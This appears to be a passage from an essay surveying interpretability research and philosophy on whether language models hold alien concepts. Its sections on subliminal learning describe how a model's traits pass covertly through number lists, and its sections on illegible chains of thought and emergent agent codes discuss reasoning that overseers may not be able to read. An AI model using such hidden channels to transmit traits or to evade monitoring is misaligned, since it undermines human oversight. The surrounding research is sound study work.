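A more direct approach is to translate a model's activations into English and measure how much information the English preserves. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a short text about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only this text and produces a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ as close to h as possible.

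Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation vector. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of the text the model was reading, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

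The descriptions have some connection with what the model does next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about someone who grabbed a carrot, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in this text to fit a mouse instead, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into an adjustment of the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme in about half of the attempts. The descriptions also contain false details. They can mention a particular king when the model has only read about his dynasty, though the general theme is usually right.

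The missing 20 to 40% of the variance may include many ordinary details that a short text leaves out, so it shouldn't be treated as the alien part of the model. The score was also still rising slowly with more training. Nor does variance measure importance, since a small difference between two vectors may change the model's answer while a large one may have no effect.

The other 60 to 80% may not correspond to human concepts either. The training objective doesn't require the text to be readable or its English meaning to describe the activation, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could use English words as a private code. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) examines this possibility with Qwen, an open model. A standard autoencoder explained 70% of the variance. One whose early training used only implausible statements did almost as well, although 99.3% of its final statements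 were implausible. Even in versions that started from plausible text, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. These experiments were smaller than the original ones, but they show that successful reconstruction doesn't prove that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. Tests like the one with the rabbit and the mouse are better evidence, because they depend on the English meaning of the edit.

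Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which internal states a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a slight change in an activation at one layer would change the model's output at that point in the text and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. They average it over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer, so that the result reflects the model's general readiness to use a word, not its use in one particular context. For an activation h, the lens then gives every token a score:

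softmax(W · norm(J h)).

Here W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for words, "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words roughly describe h. For instance, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Each token has an associated direction, and Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations built from a few of these directions. The model seems to use the J-space for deliberate reasoning. According to Anthropic, Claude's developer, once "France" is active there, the model can then name the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still speak fluently and recall simple facts, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning.

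Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, but that doesn't put them beyond human understanding. A model also tracks parts of speech and the number of characters in a line, which people can easily describe even if the model is never about to mention them. The lens is also limited to concepts that match a single token, though Gurnee and colleagues have extensions for longer phrases. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue, while English speakers call both "blue". English speakers can see the difference and describe it in two words, but a tool limited to single English words might miss it.

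This limit matters more for alien concepts because the lens can only output words from the model's vocabulary. A concept that no word fits could appear as a mixture of familiar words or not appear at all.

### Whether researchers find familiar concepts because they look for them

Many interpretability methods have a similar limit because they rely on human concepts. To train a classifier that detects truthfulness in a model's activations, someone first has to label statements as true or false. Other methods begin with a written description of a character trait, or compare parts of a network with a fixed list of visual concepts. Even when an autoencoder finds features without labels, people usually judge it by whether they can label those features.

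Pierucci and colleagues conclude that the familiar concepts researchers keep finding in models are a biased sample. They compare the situation to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of another civilisation in such a vast universe. Models may contain few or no unfamiliar concepts, or researchers may have looked mainly where they expected to find familiar ones.

The search methods are biased, but we can't infer from that what an unbiased search would find. Since models learn mostly from human text, we should expect to find many human concepts whichever method we use. Counting the possible distinctions can't show how many other concepts there are. To estimate what share is unfamiliar, researchers would have to select internal structures by their effect on the model's behaviour before trying to label them, then count how many they couldn't describe.

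Pierucci and colleagues propose a test for individual cases. A candidate for a xeno-representation, their term for a distinction that a model uses and no human concept fits, has to meet three conditions:

1. **It is stable.** Researchers can find the same structure again across different prompts and data.
2. **It is causally active.** Changing it changes what the model does in a specific and repeatable way.
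3. **It resists description.** Attempts to say what it represents give weak or shifting answers, while the structure itself stays the same.

The second condition requires an intervention. Let Z be the candidate's state and Y some measurable result, such as whether the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a". Researchers push Z from z to z + δ and check whether the probability of Y changes:

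P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)).

The word "do" means that researchers set the state themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. They should also push the activations equally far in random directions, since almost any large disturbance will change a model's output. If both words contain an "a" in 10% of normal answers, 11% after a random push, and 30% after a push along the candidate direction, then the candidate has an effect of its own. To avoid being misled by chance, researchers should choose the candidate and the result on one set of data and test them on another.

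The first two conditions are not enough, because a direction that affects the letter "a", like the imaginary echoid, might meet both and still be easy to describe.

Pierucci and colleagues offer only hypothetical examples of structures that might meet all three conditions. In one, the same feature responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids its expected ending, a legal exception that changes the meaning of a rule, and a late branch in a computer program that changes its result. A person might say that each overturns an expectation, but Pierucci and colleagues suggest that the model could be tracking a more precise relation that this phrase only approximates. If so, the feature should respond to some overturned expectations and not others, and people should be unable to say what separates them.

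An unlabelled feature may also be noise, or the product of a poor decomposition. Suppose an autoencoder finds a feature that responds to recipes, legal contracts and chess notation. The model may have a strange concept that covers all three, or the autoencoder may have had too few directions and combined three ordinary features into one. Researchers could train a larger autoencoder and see whether the feature splits into three parts, each with its own effect on the output. They could also train another from a different random start. If the feature didn't reappear, it was probably an artifact of the autoencoder.

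Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues in which autoencoder features matched understandable properties of the input but had little effect on the model's computation. The features also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the autoencoder. Futrell and Mahowald warn that an overly flexible interpretability method can find structure that isn't in the model. Conversely, Chlapanis and colleagues note that a model may contain information for which an autoencoder has no feature.

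The third condition is the hardest to establish, because failing to describe a concept may only mean that nobody has tried hard enough. AlphaZero's chess concepts might have met all three conditions until grandmasters learned them, so even if a concept meets all three, people may still be able to learn it.

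## Machine-produced text that works differently on models than on readers

Researchers had to look inside AlphaZero to find its unfamiliar chess concepts, but machine-produced text, which anyone can inspect, can also affect models in strange ways. A list of random-looking numbers can change which animal a language model names as its favourite, and a string of gibberish can get the same answer as a clear question. Such text may have content that human readers miss.

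Such text may also affect a model without meaning anything. A sleeping pill changes what a person does next, but it isn't about sleep, and the pet rock showed how easily someone can claim a meaning for anything. The word "fire" can make people leave a building, but it also has meaning. Someone who shouts it when there is no fire uses it incorrectly. It combines with other words, as in "no fire" and "fire upstairs". Its meaning also explains its effects, such as why people who hear "fire upstairs" go down rather than up. A signal might have content with only some of these features, as a ship's plague flag means something but doesn't combine with other signals. If a signal has none of them, we have no reason to credit it with content.

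### Preferences that pass through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they call subliminal learning, and *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any answers that contained more than numbers and trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about owls, but after training it picked owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026).

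To check whether training on any numbers would have this effect, researchers also train a control student on numbers that the model wrote without the instruction. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B chose cats in 3.1% of its answers before training, 2.9% after training as the control student, and 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher instructed to love cats.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reproduced the effect in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, but it varied a great deal. When the teacher's favourite politician was Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control student. Another model, Ministral 8B, hardly changed. Qwen students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did.

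Training a model on numbers can change its preference for an animal because the same weights help produce both. A tiny model could have two weights, w₁ and w₂, that both start at 0. It prints the number n = w₁ + w₂, and its preference for owls is m = w₂. Raising w₂ to 1 creates a teacher that prefers owls and prints 1. A student with the original weights then learns to print 1 as well. Training changes each weight in proportion to its influence on n, so both weights rise to ½. The student's preference for owls therefore also rises to ½, although it was trained only on n.

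Now suppose a differently built model prints n = w₁ − w₂. Learning to print 1 raises its w₁ to ½ and lowers its w₂ to −½. Its liking for owls therefore falls, whereas learning to print the same number raised the first model's liking for them.

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student towards the teacher if both started from the same weights. They found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which suggested that a shared start was necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found transfer without a shared start. They used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and looked for students that preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than any control student did.

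| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

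Transfer between different models is possible, but much rarer and weaker. In many of the strongest cases, the Pythia students were trained so much that they became worse at predicting ordinary text.

Researchers disagree about which training methods produce the effect. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they trained a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all of a model's weights. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, and Tang and colleagues found it when training all the weights. Nief and colleagues also showed that the effect can depend heavily on context. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test began with the same standing instruction as its training, "You are Qwen", but in only 12.9% without it.

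### Whether the numbers mean anything

Gisler and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on the ordinary meaning of a text. They had a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrase sentences, and another model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning. When the sentences had nothing to do with animals, a student trained on the paraphrases had a preference for dolphins 19.1 points above a control student's. When the sentences insulted dolphins, as in "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing", the difference was still 18.1 points. Paraphrases of the same insults by a teacher with no preference had no significant effect, so repeated mention of dolphins doesn't explain the result. They tested only one model, GPT-4.1 nano, and found strong effects for only two of five animals. In those two cases, the preference seems to have passed through the choice of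 words, regardless of what the sentences meant.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report what they consider strong evidence that accidental connections in the weights play a key part in passing on the teacher's trait, though not proof that nothing else does. They added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared. If meaningful associations carried the preference, for instance because cats have nine lives and a cat-loving teacher prints more nines, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times in another. They also note that Cloud and colleagues showed the teacher's data to models in a prompt, without training them on it, and that this did not reveal the trait. One might expect a model to be able to read the trait there if the choice of words or numbers had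 a hidden content of its own, such as "dolphins are wonderful".

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced most of the effect to a single vector. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar one. When they removed this shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Students also acquired random vectors that the researchers had added to a teacher's activations, so training copies a shift whether or not it represents anything.

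Pierucci and colleagues suggest that representations with no human counterpart could spread among models that exchange readable text. The random vectors show that something can spread this way between copies of one model, but what spreads need not have any content.

The numbers also often don't combine the way meanings would. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) told teacher models to love two colours at once. If the numbers meant "I love blue and I love indigo", the student should come to favour both. But when the two colours shifted the model's activations in opposed directions, the student's preference for one colour rose and its preference for the other fell, compared with a control student, in 58% of cases. The same split occurred in 22% of cases when the colours shifted the activations in similar directions.

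Morgulis and Hewitt tried to transmit whole claims from a teacher model to student models, such as that Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple. Instructing the teacher didn't work. They had more success when they trained one vector to make the model produce the sentence and added that vector to the teacher's activations. Students then gave the sentence a higher probability. However, a single vector for a whole sentence is no evidence of separate parts for "Obama" and "Apple" that could appear in other claims.

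In some models, the signal hardly depends on how the numbers are arranged. When Tang and colleagues replaced each number with one drawn at random, preserving only the overall frequencies of the teacher's numbers, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers sharply reduced transfer in a larger model, so order can matter. But a signal can depend on order even if its parts have no meaning, like the combination to a safe.

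The numbers carry information about the teacher. Zhao and Zhong found that related colours tend to change a teacher's numbers in similar ways, and that students often acquire a related preference instead of the teacher's. In 678 of 900 tests, some other trait increased more than the teacher's. A teacher that preferred vermilion made its student about 50,000 times as likely to answer "red" to a typical question, but only about 1.2 times as likely to answer "vermilion".

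Nobody would conclude from this that the numbers were false or that the teacher had misused them. Paul Grice distinguished what words mean from natural meaning, the sense in which spots mean measles. Spots can't be wrong, even when they mislead a doctor. The numbers mean a love of red things in this natural sense, because they are a trace of the teacher's state. Two engineers could agree to use such traces as a code, and their messages could then be false. But the meaning of those messages would come from the agreement, so it would be a meaning that people share.

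### Gibberish that works as a prompt

Garbled prompts take effect at once, without any training. In *Prompts Have Evil Twins* (2024), Rimon Melamed and colleagues collected the responses that a model gave to an ordinary prompt p. They then searched for another string q that made those responses as likely as possible. The quantity to reduce is the average, over the responses r, of

log P(r | p) − log P(r | q),

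which is 0 if the model treats the two strings alike. Many of the strings they found were unintelligible to people, yet some also worked on models other than the one used in the search.

An evil twin could still be a mere trigger, like a jukebox button that reliably plays a certain song but doesn't describe it. The string would be better evidence of content if it also worked in combination with text that wasn't used in the search for it.

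*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Keyu Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that models could often answer ordinary questions about passages given to them in garbled form. A correct answer depends on both the question and the facts in the original passage, so what the garbled text is about helps explain the result. Models trained on garbled instructions also won an average of 49.71% of comparisons against models trained on the normal versions, where 50% would be a tie.

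These strings therefore do much better on the test than the owl-loving model's numbers. But Duan and colleagues conclude that the models ignore the noise and infer the meaning from the remaining words, much as a person might reconstruct a smudged telegram. If that is right, the strings are strange in form but carry the ordinary content of the original passage.

### Odd words in reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers but may not reward readable reasoning. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 models described reasoning that mixed languages. Rewarding the model for keeping to one language reduced the mixing but slightly lowered its performance.

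Arun Jose examined 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). The models trained to reason, except Claude, sometimes wrote passages that neither people nor other models could follow, and then gave a readable answer. Also in 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" repeatedly appeared in odd places in the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3.

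Such words might have private meanings, but they might also be leftovers of training. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, an attempt consisting of the words a₁, …, a_T changes the model's weights in proportion to

R × (∇log P(a₁) + … + ∇log P(a_T)).

R is how much better the attempt did than average, and each ∇log P(aₜ) is the direction of weight change that makes that word more likely. The same R multiplies every word's gradient, so a useless "overshadow" in a successful attempt becomes more likely along with the steps that solved the problem. These accidental gains and losses would cancel out over an unlimited number of attempts. Real training uses a limited number, so some remain, and a reward that ignores style does nothing to move the text back towards English.

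When Jose made models rely only on the readable parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the unreadable parts have some use. But the cuts also left gaps in the readable text, which may have confused the models regardless of what the removed passages meant. When Jose had a model attempt the same questions repeatedly, its more readable attempts were no less accurate, so models don't seem to reason better in strange language.

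Text can also help a model without having any content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small models to print rows of dots before answering. With the dots, the models solved problems that they couldn't solve by answering immediately. Each extra token, even a meaningless one, lets a network do more computation.

To establish that a word has a private meaning for a model, researchers would have to show more than that the word matters. If "overshadow" tends to appear just before a model abandons a plan, for example, they could replace it with "reject" and see whether the model continues in the same way. They could also write "not overshadow" and see whether the model keeps the plan. If both worked, they could reasonably say that the model misused the word in the rare cases where it wrote "overshadow" and then followed the plan anyway.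 The word would then have a private meaning, but that meaning would be the familiar one of "reject", just as new slang often has an old meaning. Its content would be alien only if no English phrase could replace it, and Jose's results don't identify any word like that.

### Codes that arise between agents

Programs that train together are more likely to develop real codes, because each can succeed only by responding correctly to the other's signals. In the Talking Heads experiment, which began in the 1990s, pairs of programs viewed coloured shapes through movable cameras and developed shared words for the shapes.

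In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained programs to bargain in English. When both sides learned from the deals they made, their messages drifted away from English, so the researchers let only one side learn.

Also in 2017, Satwik Kottur and colleagues studied programs that had to communicate about 64 objects, each with one of four shapes, four colours and four styles. With a large enough vocabulary, the programs could give each object its own symbol. Such a symbol can be right or wrong, but it has no parts that the programs could reuse to describe a new object. The programs developed separate symbols for properties such as colour and shape only when the researchers restricted the vocabulary and one program's memory. They could then combine these symbols to describe unfamiliar objects.

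In 2018, Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni questioned what such symbols represent. They studied programs that had learned to signal to each other which of two photographs was the target. The programs could do the same with images of pure noise, so their symbols seemed to depend on low-level visual patterns rather than on the dogs or chairs that people saw in the photographs. Such a symbol could still be wrong, by picking out the wrong image, and the pattern it tracked would explain its use. That makes it a better candidate for alien content than the owl-lover's numbers, although people might be able to describe the pattern once they found it.

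In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had language-model agents coin words for things that have no name. The researchers generated images of strange creatures, rocks and artefacts that a robot might find on another planet. In each round, one agent picked an image and invented or recalled a word for it, and a second agent saw the same image and gave its own word. The round succeeded if the words matched. After every round, both agents adjusted their confidence in the words they had used.

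Nearly every round fails at first because each agent coins its own words. In one run with five agents and five images, the first success came at round 35 and the last failure at round 165. By then, all five agents used the same word for each image. Two agents with three images needed about 16 rounds on average to reach 95% agreement, while twenty agents with ten images needed about 4,572.

Once the agents agree on their words, an agent that uses the word for a rock when it sees a creature is making a mistake by the group's standard. The image also explains why two agents that have never played each other use the same word. The game involves one word at a time, so it doesn't test how words combine. The word also doesn't have to tell the second agent anything, because that agent is already looking at the image. A harder test would require the second agent to use the word to find the right image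 among several.

There is good reason to think these coined words have content, but the content isn't very alien. The agents process images with CLIP, an existing program that was trained on pictures with human captions, and Sendra-Arranz and colleagues also use it to link each new word to the closest English ones, such as "rock" or "creature". A person could learn the agents' whole vocabulary from ten labelled pictures.

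## Translating, approximating and learning concepts that humans lack

Ten labelled pictures are enough to teach the agents' words because people can already tell the pictured things apart. The factor behind the falling lifespans might be harder to teach. Suppose the data-mining system labels it "F" and doctors want to know what "F" means. Ideally they would find an English word or phrase with exactly the same content. If F is a known disease, its name will do. A concept without a single English word can still be explained in a phrase. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch word "gezelligheid", which covers warmth, coziness and sometimes friendship in company.

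Exact translation requires both languages to have the same content, so F can't be translated exactly in the harder version of the example, where no human content matches it. Davidson argued that nothing could count as a language if translation failed completely. Cappelen and Dever think such a language is possible, and they describe two alternatives to translation for dealing with a machine's outputs. In bridging, people match the alien content to the most suitable content of their own. In integration, which is more ambitious, people acquire the alien content itself.

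### Bridging by similarity and by shared parts

Humans can most easily interpret alien content when some human content is similar to it. Gottlob Frege thought that two speakers rarely attach exactly the same sense to a name. One may think of Aristotle as Plato's pupil and another as Alexander's teacher, but they can still communicate if the two senses are close enough. Cappelen and Dever suggest that, in the extreme case, it may be enough for both senses to pick out the same man.

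For F, the similar content might be the infection that fits 95 of the 100 cases. Knowledge maximization would make the infection the meaning of "F". But a doctor who treats "infection" as only an approximate translation would say that the system is right about all 100 cases and that her word is wrong about five. She then has a reason to study those five patients. F and the infection might also differ more often in another town.

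Two contents can also share a part. A description of a painting might include the woman by the window but leave out exactly how the light falls. An alien content might similarly combine something familiar with something that people can't express. People would understand the familiar part, so their understanding would be correct but incomplete.

Sometimes human contents are richer than the machine's. Translating the English word "blue" into Russian is a small version of this problem, because Russian has two words for blue. A translator can offer both, which is accurate but clumsy, or choose one, which adds a distinction that the English speaker didn't make.

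### Bridging by role

Cappelen and Dever are most interested in cases where the contents are neither similar nor overlapping. They take their examples from philosophers' theories of what contents are. These theories differ so deeply that if a different one were true of each of two communities, the communities could not translate each other's sentences.

In one example, an expressivist community uses sentences to express states of mind, and a representationalist community uses them to describe the world. "Ouch" expresses pain without describing anything, so no description has the same content. But people can report any state of mind they can express, so a representationalist can treat "ouch" as "I am in pain", and "Murder is wrong" as "I disapprove of murder".

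The hearer learns a good deal about the speaker from this mapping, but it doesn't preserve disagreement. If Ann says that murder is wrong and Bob says that it isn't, they disagree. The mapping turns their claims into reports that Ann disapproves of murder and that Bob doesn't, and both reports can be true.

The mapping would also change what some machine outputs are about. Suppose a system's output is a requirement that the user think rain at least twice as likely as snow. The mapping would turn this into the report "The system treats rain as at least twice as likely as snow". A user could decide to pack an umbrella based on this report, but it describes the system, whereas the original output was about what the user should think of the weather.

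The other example comes from David Lewis, who held that the content of a belief or sentence is a property that the speaker ascribes to herself. When Ann says "I am hungry", the content is the property of being hungry. A property is not true or false by itself, but Ann can be right or wrong to ascribe it to herself. A hearer who thinks that contents are propositions can use this to map in one direction, and Lewis's followers can map back:

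- The property P, self-ascribed by speaker A, becomes the proposition that A has P.
- The proposition that φ becomes the property of inhabiting a world where φ is true.

Mapping what Ann said to a proposition and then back to a property does not restore the original content. Her property of being hungry becomes the proposition that Ann is hungry, which then becomes the property of inhabiting a world where Ann is hungry. Bob has that property too, even if he is not hungry.

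The mapping can lose information that matters for action. Imagine that Ann has lost her memory and hears someone shout that Ann's coat is on fire. She may believe it and look around for Ann. She will pull the coat off only when she thinks "My coat is on fire". The mapping also assigns Ann and Bob different propositions when each says "I am hungry", although on Lewis's view they express the same content. Mapping a sentence such as "Brutus stabbed Caesar" to a property, as a follower of Lewis does, loses much less, because in any given world either everyone has that property or no one does.

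These mappings allow what Cappelen and Dever call "communication*", which is enough like communication to be useful. To find a good mapping, they again look at what we use contents for. For example, "Ann is hungry" is a good substitute for what Ann said because it explains why she is walking to the kitchen.

It is much harder to know what role a content plays in a machine than in a human. Whichever theory they hold, philosophers know what "ouch" does because they say it themselves. Nobody could find a substitute for the imaginary economic system's output "K7" without first studying the games the system plays and how it uses the results. Bridging by role can therefore be no better than the research into the system.

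### Two meanings for "gloobish"

To integrate an alien content, people need a word that expresses it. Cappelen and Dever invent the word "gloobish" for a feature that an AI system picks out by flashing a red light. They distinguish two ways the word could depend on the machine.

With semantic deference, the machine is part of the word's meaning, so "gloobish" means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". With metasemantic deference, the machine determines the meaning without being part of it. If the feature it picks out is P, then "gloobish" means P.

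As long as the light picks out P, both versions apply to the same things, so they have the same extension, but their intensions differ. If the engineers had wired the light to a different property, Q, then the things with Q would be gloobish on the version whose meaning includes the machine, while the things with P would still be gloobish on the version that means P.

Semantic deference is easy to achieve by stipulation, but it accomplishes little. Cappelen and Dever stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means in Greek. A person who knows no Greek can now use the word but has learned nothing about the poem, and quoting the Greek would have worked as well. Metasemantic deference would bring the alien content into human language, but Cappelen and Dever see two obstacles to it.

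Two obstacles may prevent humans from acquiring a machine's meanings by deferring to it. First, deferring to someone may involve respecting them and thinking that they know more about the subject, as Burge's patient does when he defers to his doctor about arthritis. An AI system may not be a sensible object of respect, and it may have nothing that counts as knowledge. Second, deference may fix meanings only between humans. A machine's language might require some alien form of deference, or outsiders might be unable to acquire its meanings by deferring at all.

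Whether people can learn what a machine's outputs mean depends on what gives those outputs their meaning. If the meaning comes from causal contact with other users, people might only need to interact with the system for a while. If it requires shared conventions of truthfulness and trust, people may be unable to learn it, because the system may be unable to take part in conventions.

People might avoid both obstacles by deferring to the samples. A doctor could collect the things that made the light flash and use "gloobish" for whatever property they share, much as people used "water" in 1750. The doctor would not have to respect the machine to do this. But the samples, like SmartCredit's training records, would share more than one property, so the doctor's word might refer to a different one from the machine's.

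People might successfully defer to a machine for the meaning of a word and still not understand it. Putnam's word "elm" applied to elms although he couldn't recognise one. If "gloobish" means P only because everyone who uses it defers to the machine, people can use a word for P without any of them knowing what P is.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues make the same distinction in their argument for new words. They claim that a new word lets people refer to a machine's concept concisely, but admit that people must still learn the concept. They think new words will work best for concepts just beyond what people already understand.

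Hewitt and colleagues also argue that existing words encourage people to see familiar concepts in machines. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity followed whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new label, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that the concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet worked out.

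Hewitt and colleagues accept that an English description may exist for any concept, but they argue that new words are still useful. It would be tedious to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it, and a short word combines easily with others, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good argument for new vocabulary, but it covers only concepts that people could describe, so it doesn't help with contents that no description captures.

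In one small experiment, researchers tried to capture what a model considers a good answer. They sampled several answers to each question from Google's model Gemma and had Gemma score them. They then trained a new word, "good" with a subscript M, on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they used the new word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma wrote effusively and gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5. When they asked for "extremely not good" answers, the average was 3.2, and in their example Gemma refused to give a recipe for tiramisu. The difference in scores is modest, but readers can learn something about Gemma's standards from such examples.

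### Asking a model what a new word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed this method and tested it on a small version of Gemma 3. The researchers added a new word to the model's vocabulary, gave it the vector of an unrelated word such as "single", and kept every other number in the model fixed. They then showed the model 2,100 examples. Each was a question followed by a request for an answer of the new kind, together with one answer that had the desired feature and one ordinary answer. Training adjusted only the new vector e, so as to minimise

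average of L(question with the new word, desired answer, ordinary answer).

The loss L falls as the desired answer becomes more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the ordinary answer. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.

The researchers then asked the model what the word meant. They requested synonyms and also put twelve open questions to it, such as what answers of this kind are like. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into a single instruction. To check an explanation, the researchers removed the new word from the request, put the explanation in its place, and measured how far the answers moved towards the training examples:

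share of the gap closed = (score − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score).

For instance, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for one word averaged 1.2. An explanation that brought the average down to 22 would close half the gap.

| Feature of the training answers | New word | Long explanation | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
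| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long explanations did nearly as well as the words, although the training examples never described the features. In Cappelen and Dever's terms, an explanation that passes this check is a good bridge by role, because it does the same job in a request as the word it replaces.

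An explanation can serve the same function as a word without having the same content. The explanation of the word for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word, random characters or an incomplete sentence. Such answers are certainly wrong, and they scored higher for wrongness than the training answers. But someone who learned the word from this explanation would not recognise a fluent, well-organised mistake as an example of it.

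The explanations may also depend less on Gemma's understanding of the new word than they seem to. The questions contained the word, so Gemma's replies could show the feature as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", where Gemini may have just detected how often the replies used "like". A summariser could similarly identify flattery from flattering replies.

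Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for synonyms that work for models but look wrong to human readers. When they asked for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, one suggestion was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash had never seen the new word, but asking it for a lack answer reduced its median length from 37 sentences to 4. Another machine-only synonym is "unrivaled", which made answers more flattering.

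These words are strange in form, but they convey something familiar to the models. Gemma's "lack" recipe for tiramisu had a plainly terse ending: "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the work, a plain request for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone. The training answers may therefore have shared a style that the researchers' label missed and "lack" captured better. People could learn this use of "lack" from a few examples, as they learn slang.

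Models can also handle new human words poorly. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, who replaced one word in a sentence with a recently coined near-synonym. This nearly halved machine translation quality on average.

The seven features in the table are all human concepts that the researchers chose in advance. Another experiment used something closer to a machine's concept. The researchers trained three words together, one for short answers, one for answers with many numbers, and one for answers that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer. A reader can't easily tell which of two answers is more probable under Gemini. Gemma produced answers more probable than the reference 67% of the time when the request used the trained word, but only 28% of the time when the request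 contained five examples instead.

The word for probable answers resembles "gloobish". The researchers can define it in one line by mentioning Gemini, but the definition doesn't identify what the answers have in common. Gemma learned to produce them, but the experiment didn't test whether a person could. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that nobody knows under what conditions models can explain what they have learned, and that they may do worse when a task is less closely tied to particular words.

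### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, McGrath and colleagues found that they could read many human chess concepts from its network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

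AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others it rated lower, and searched for a vector v that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

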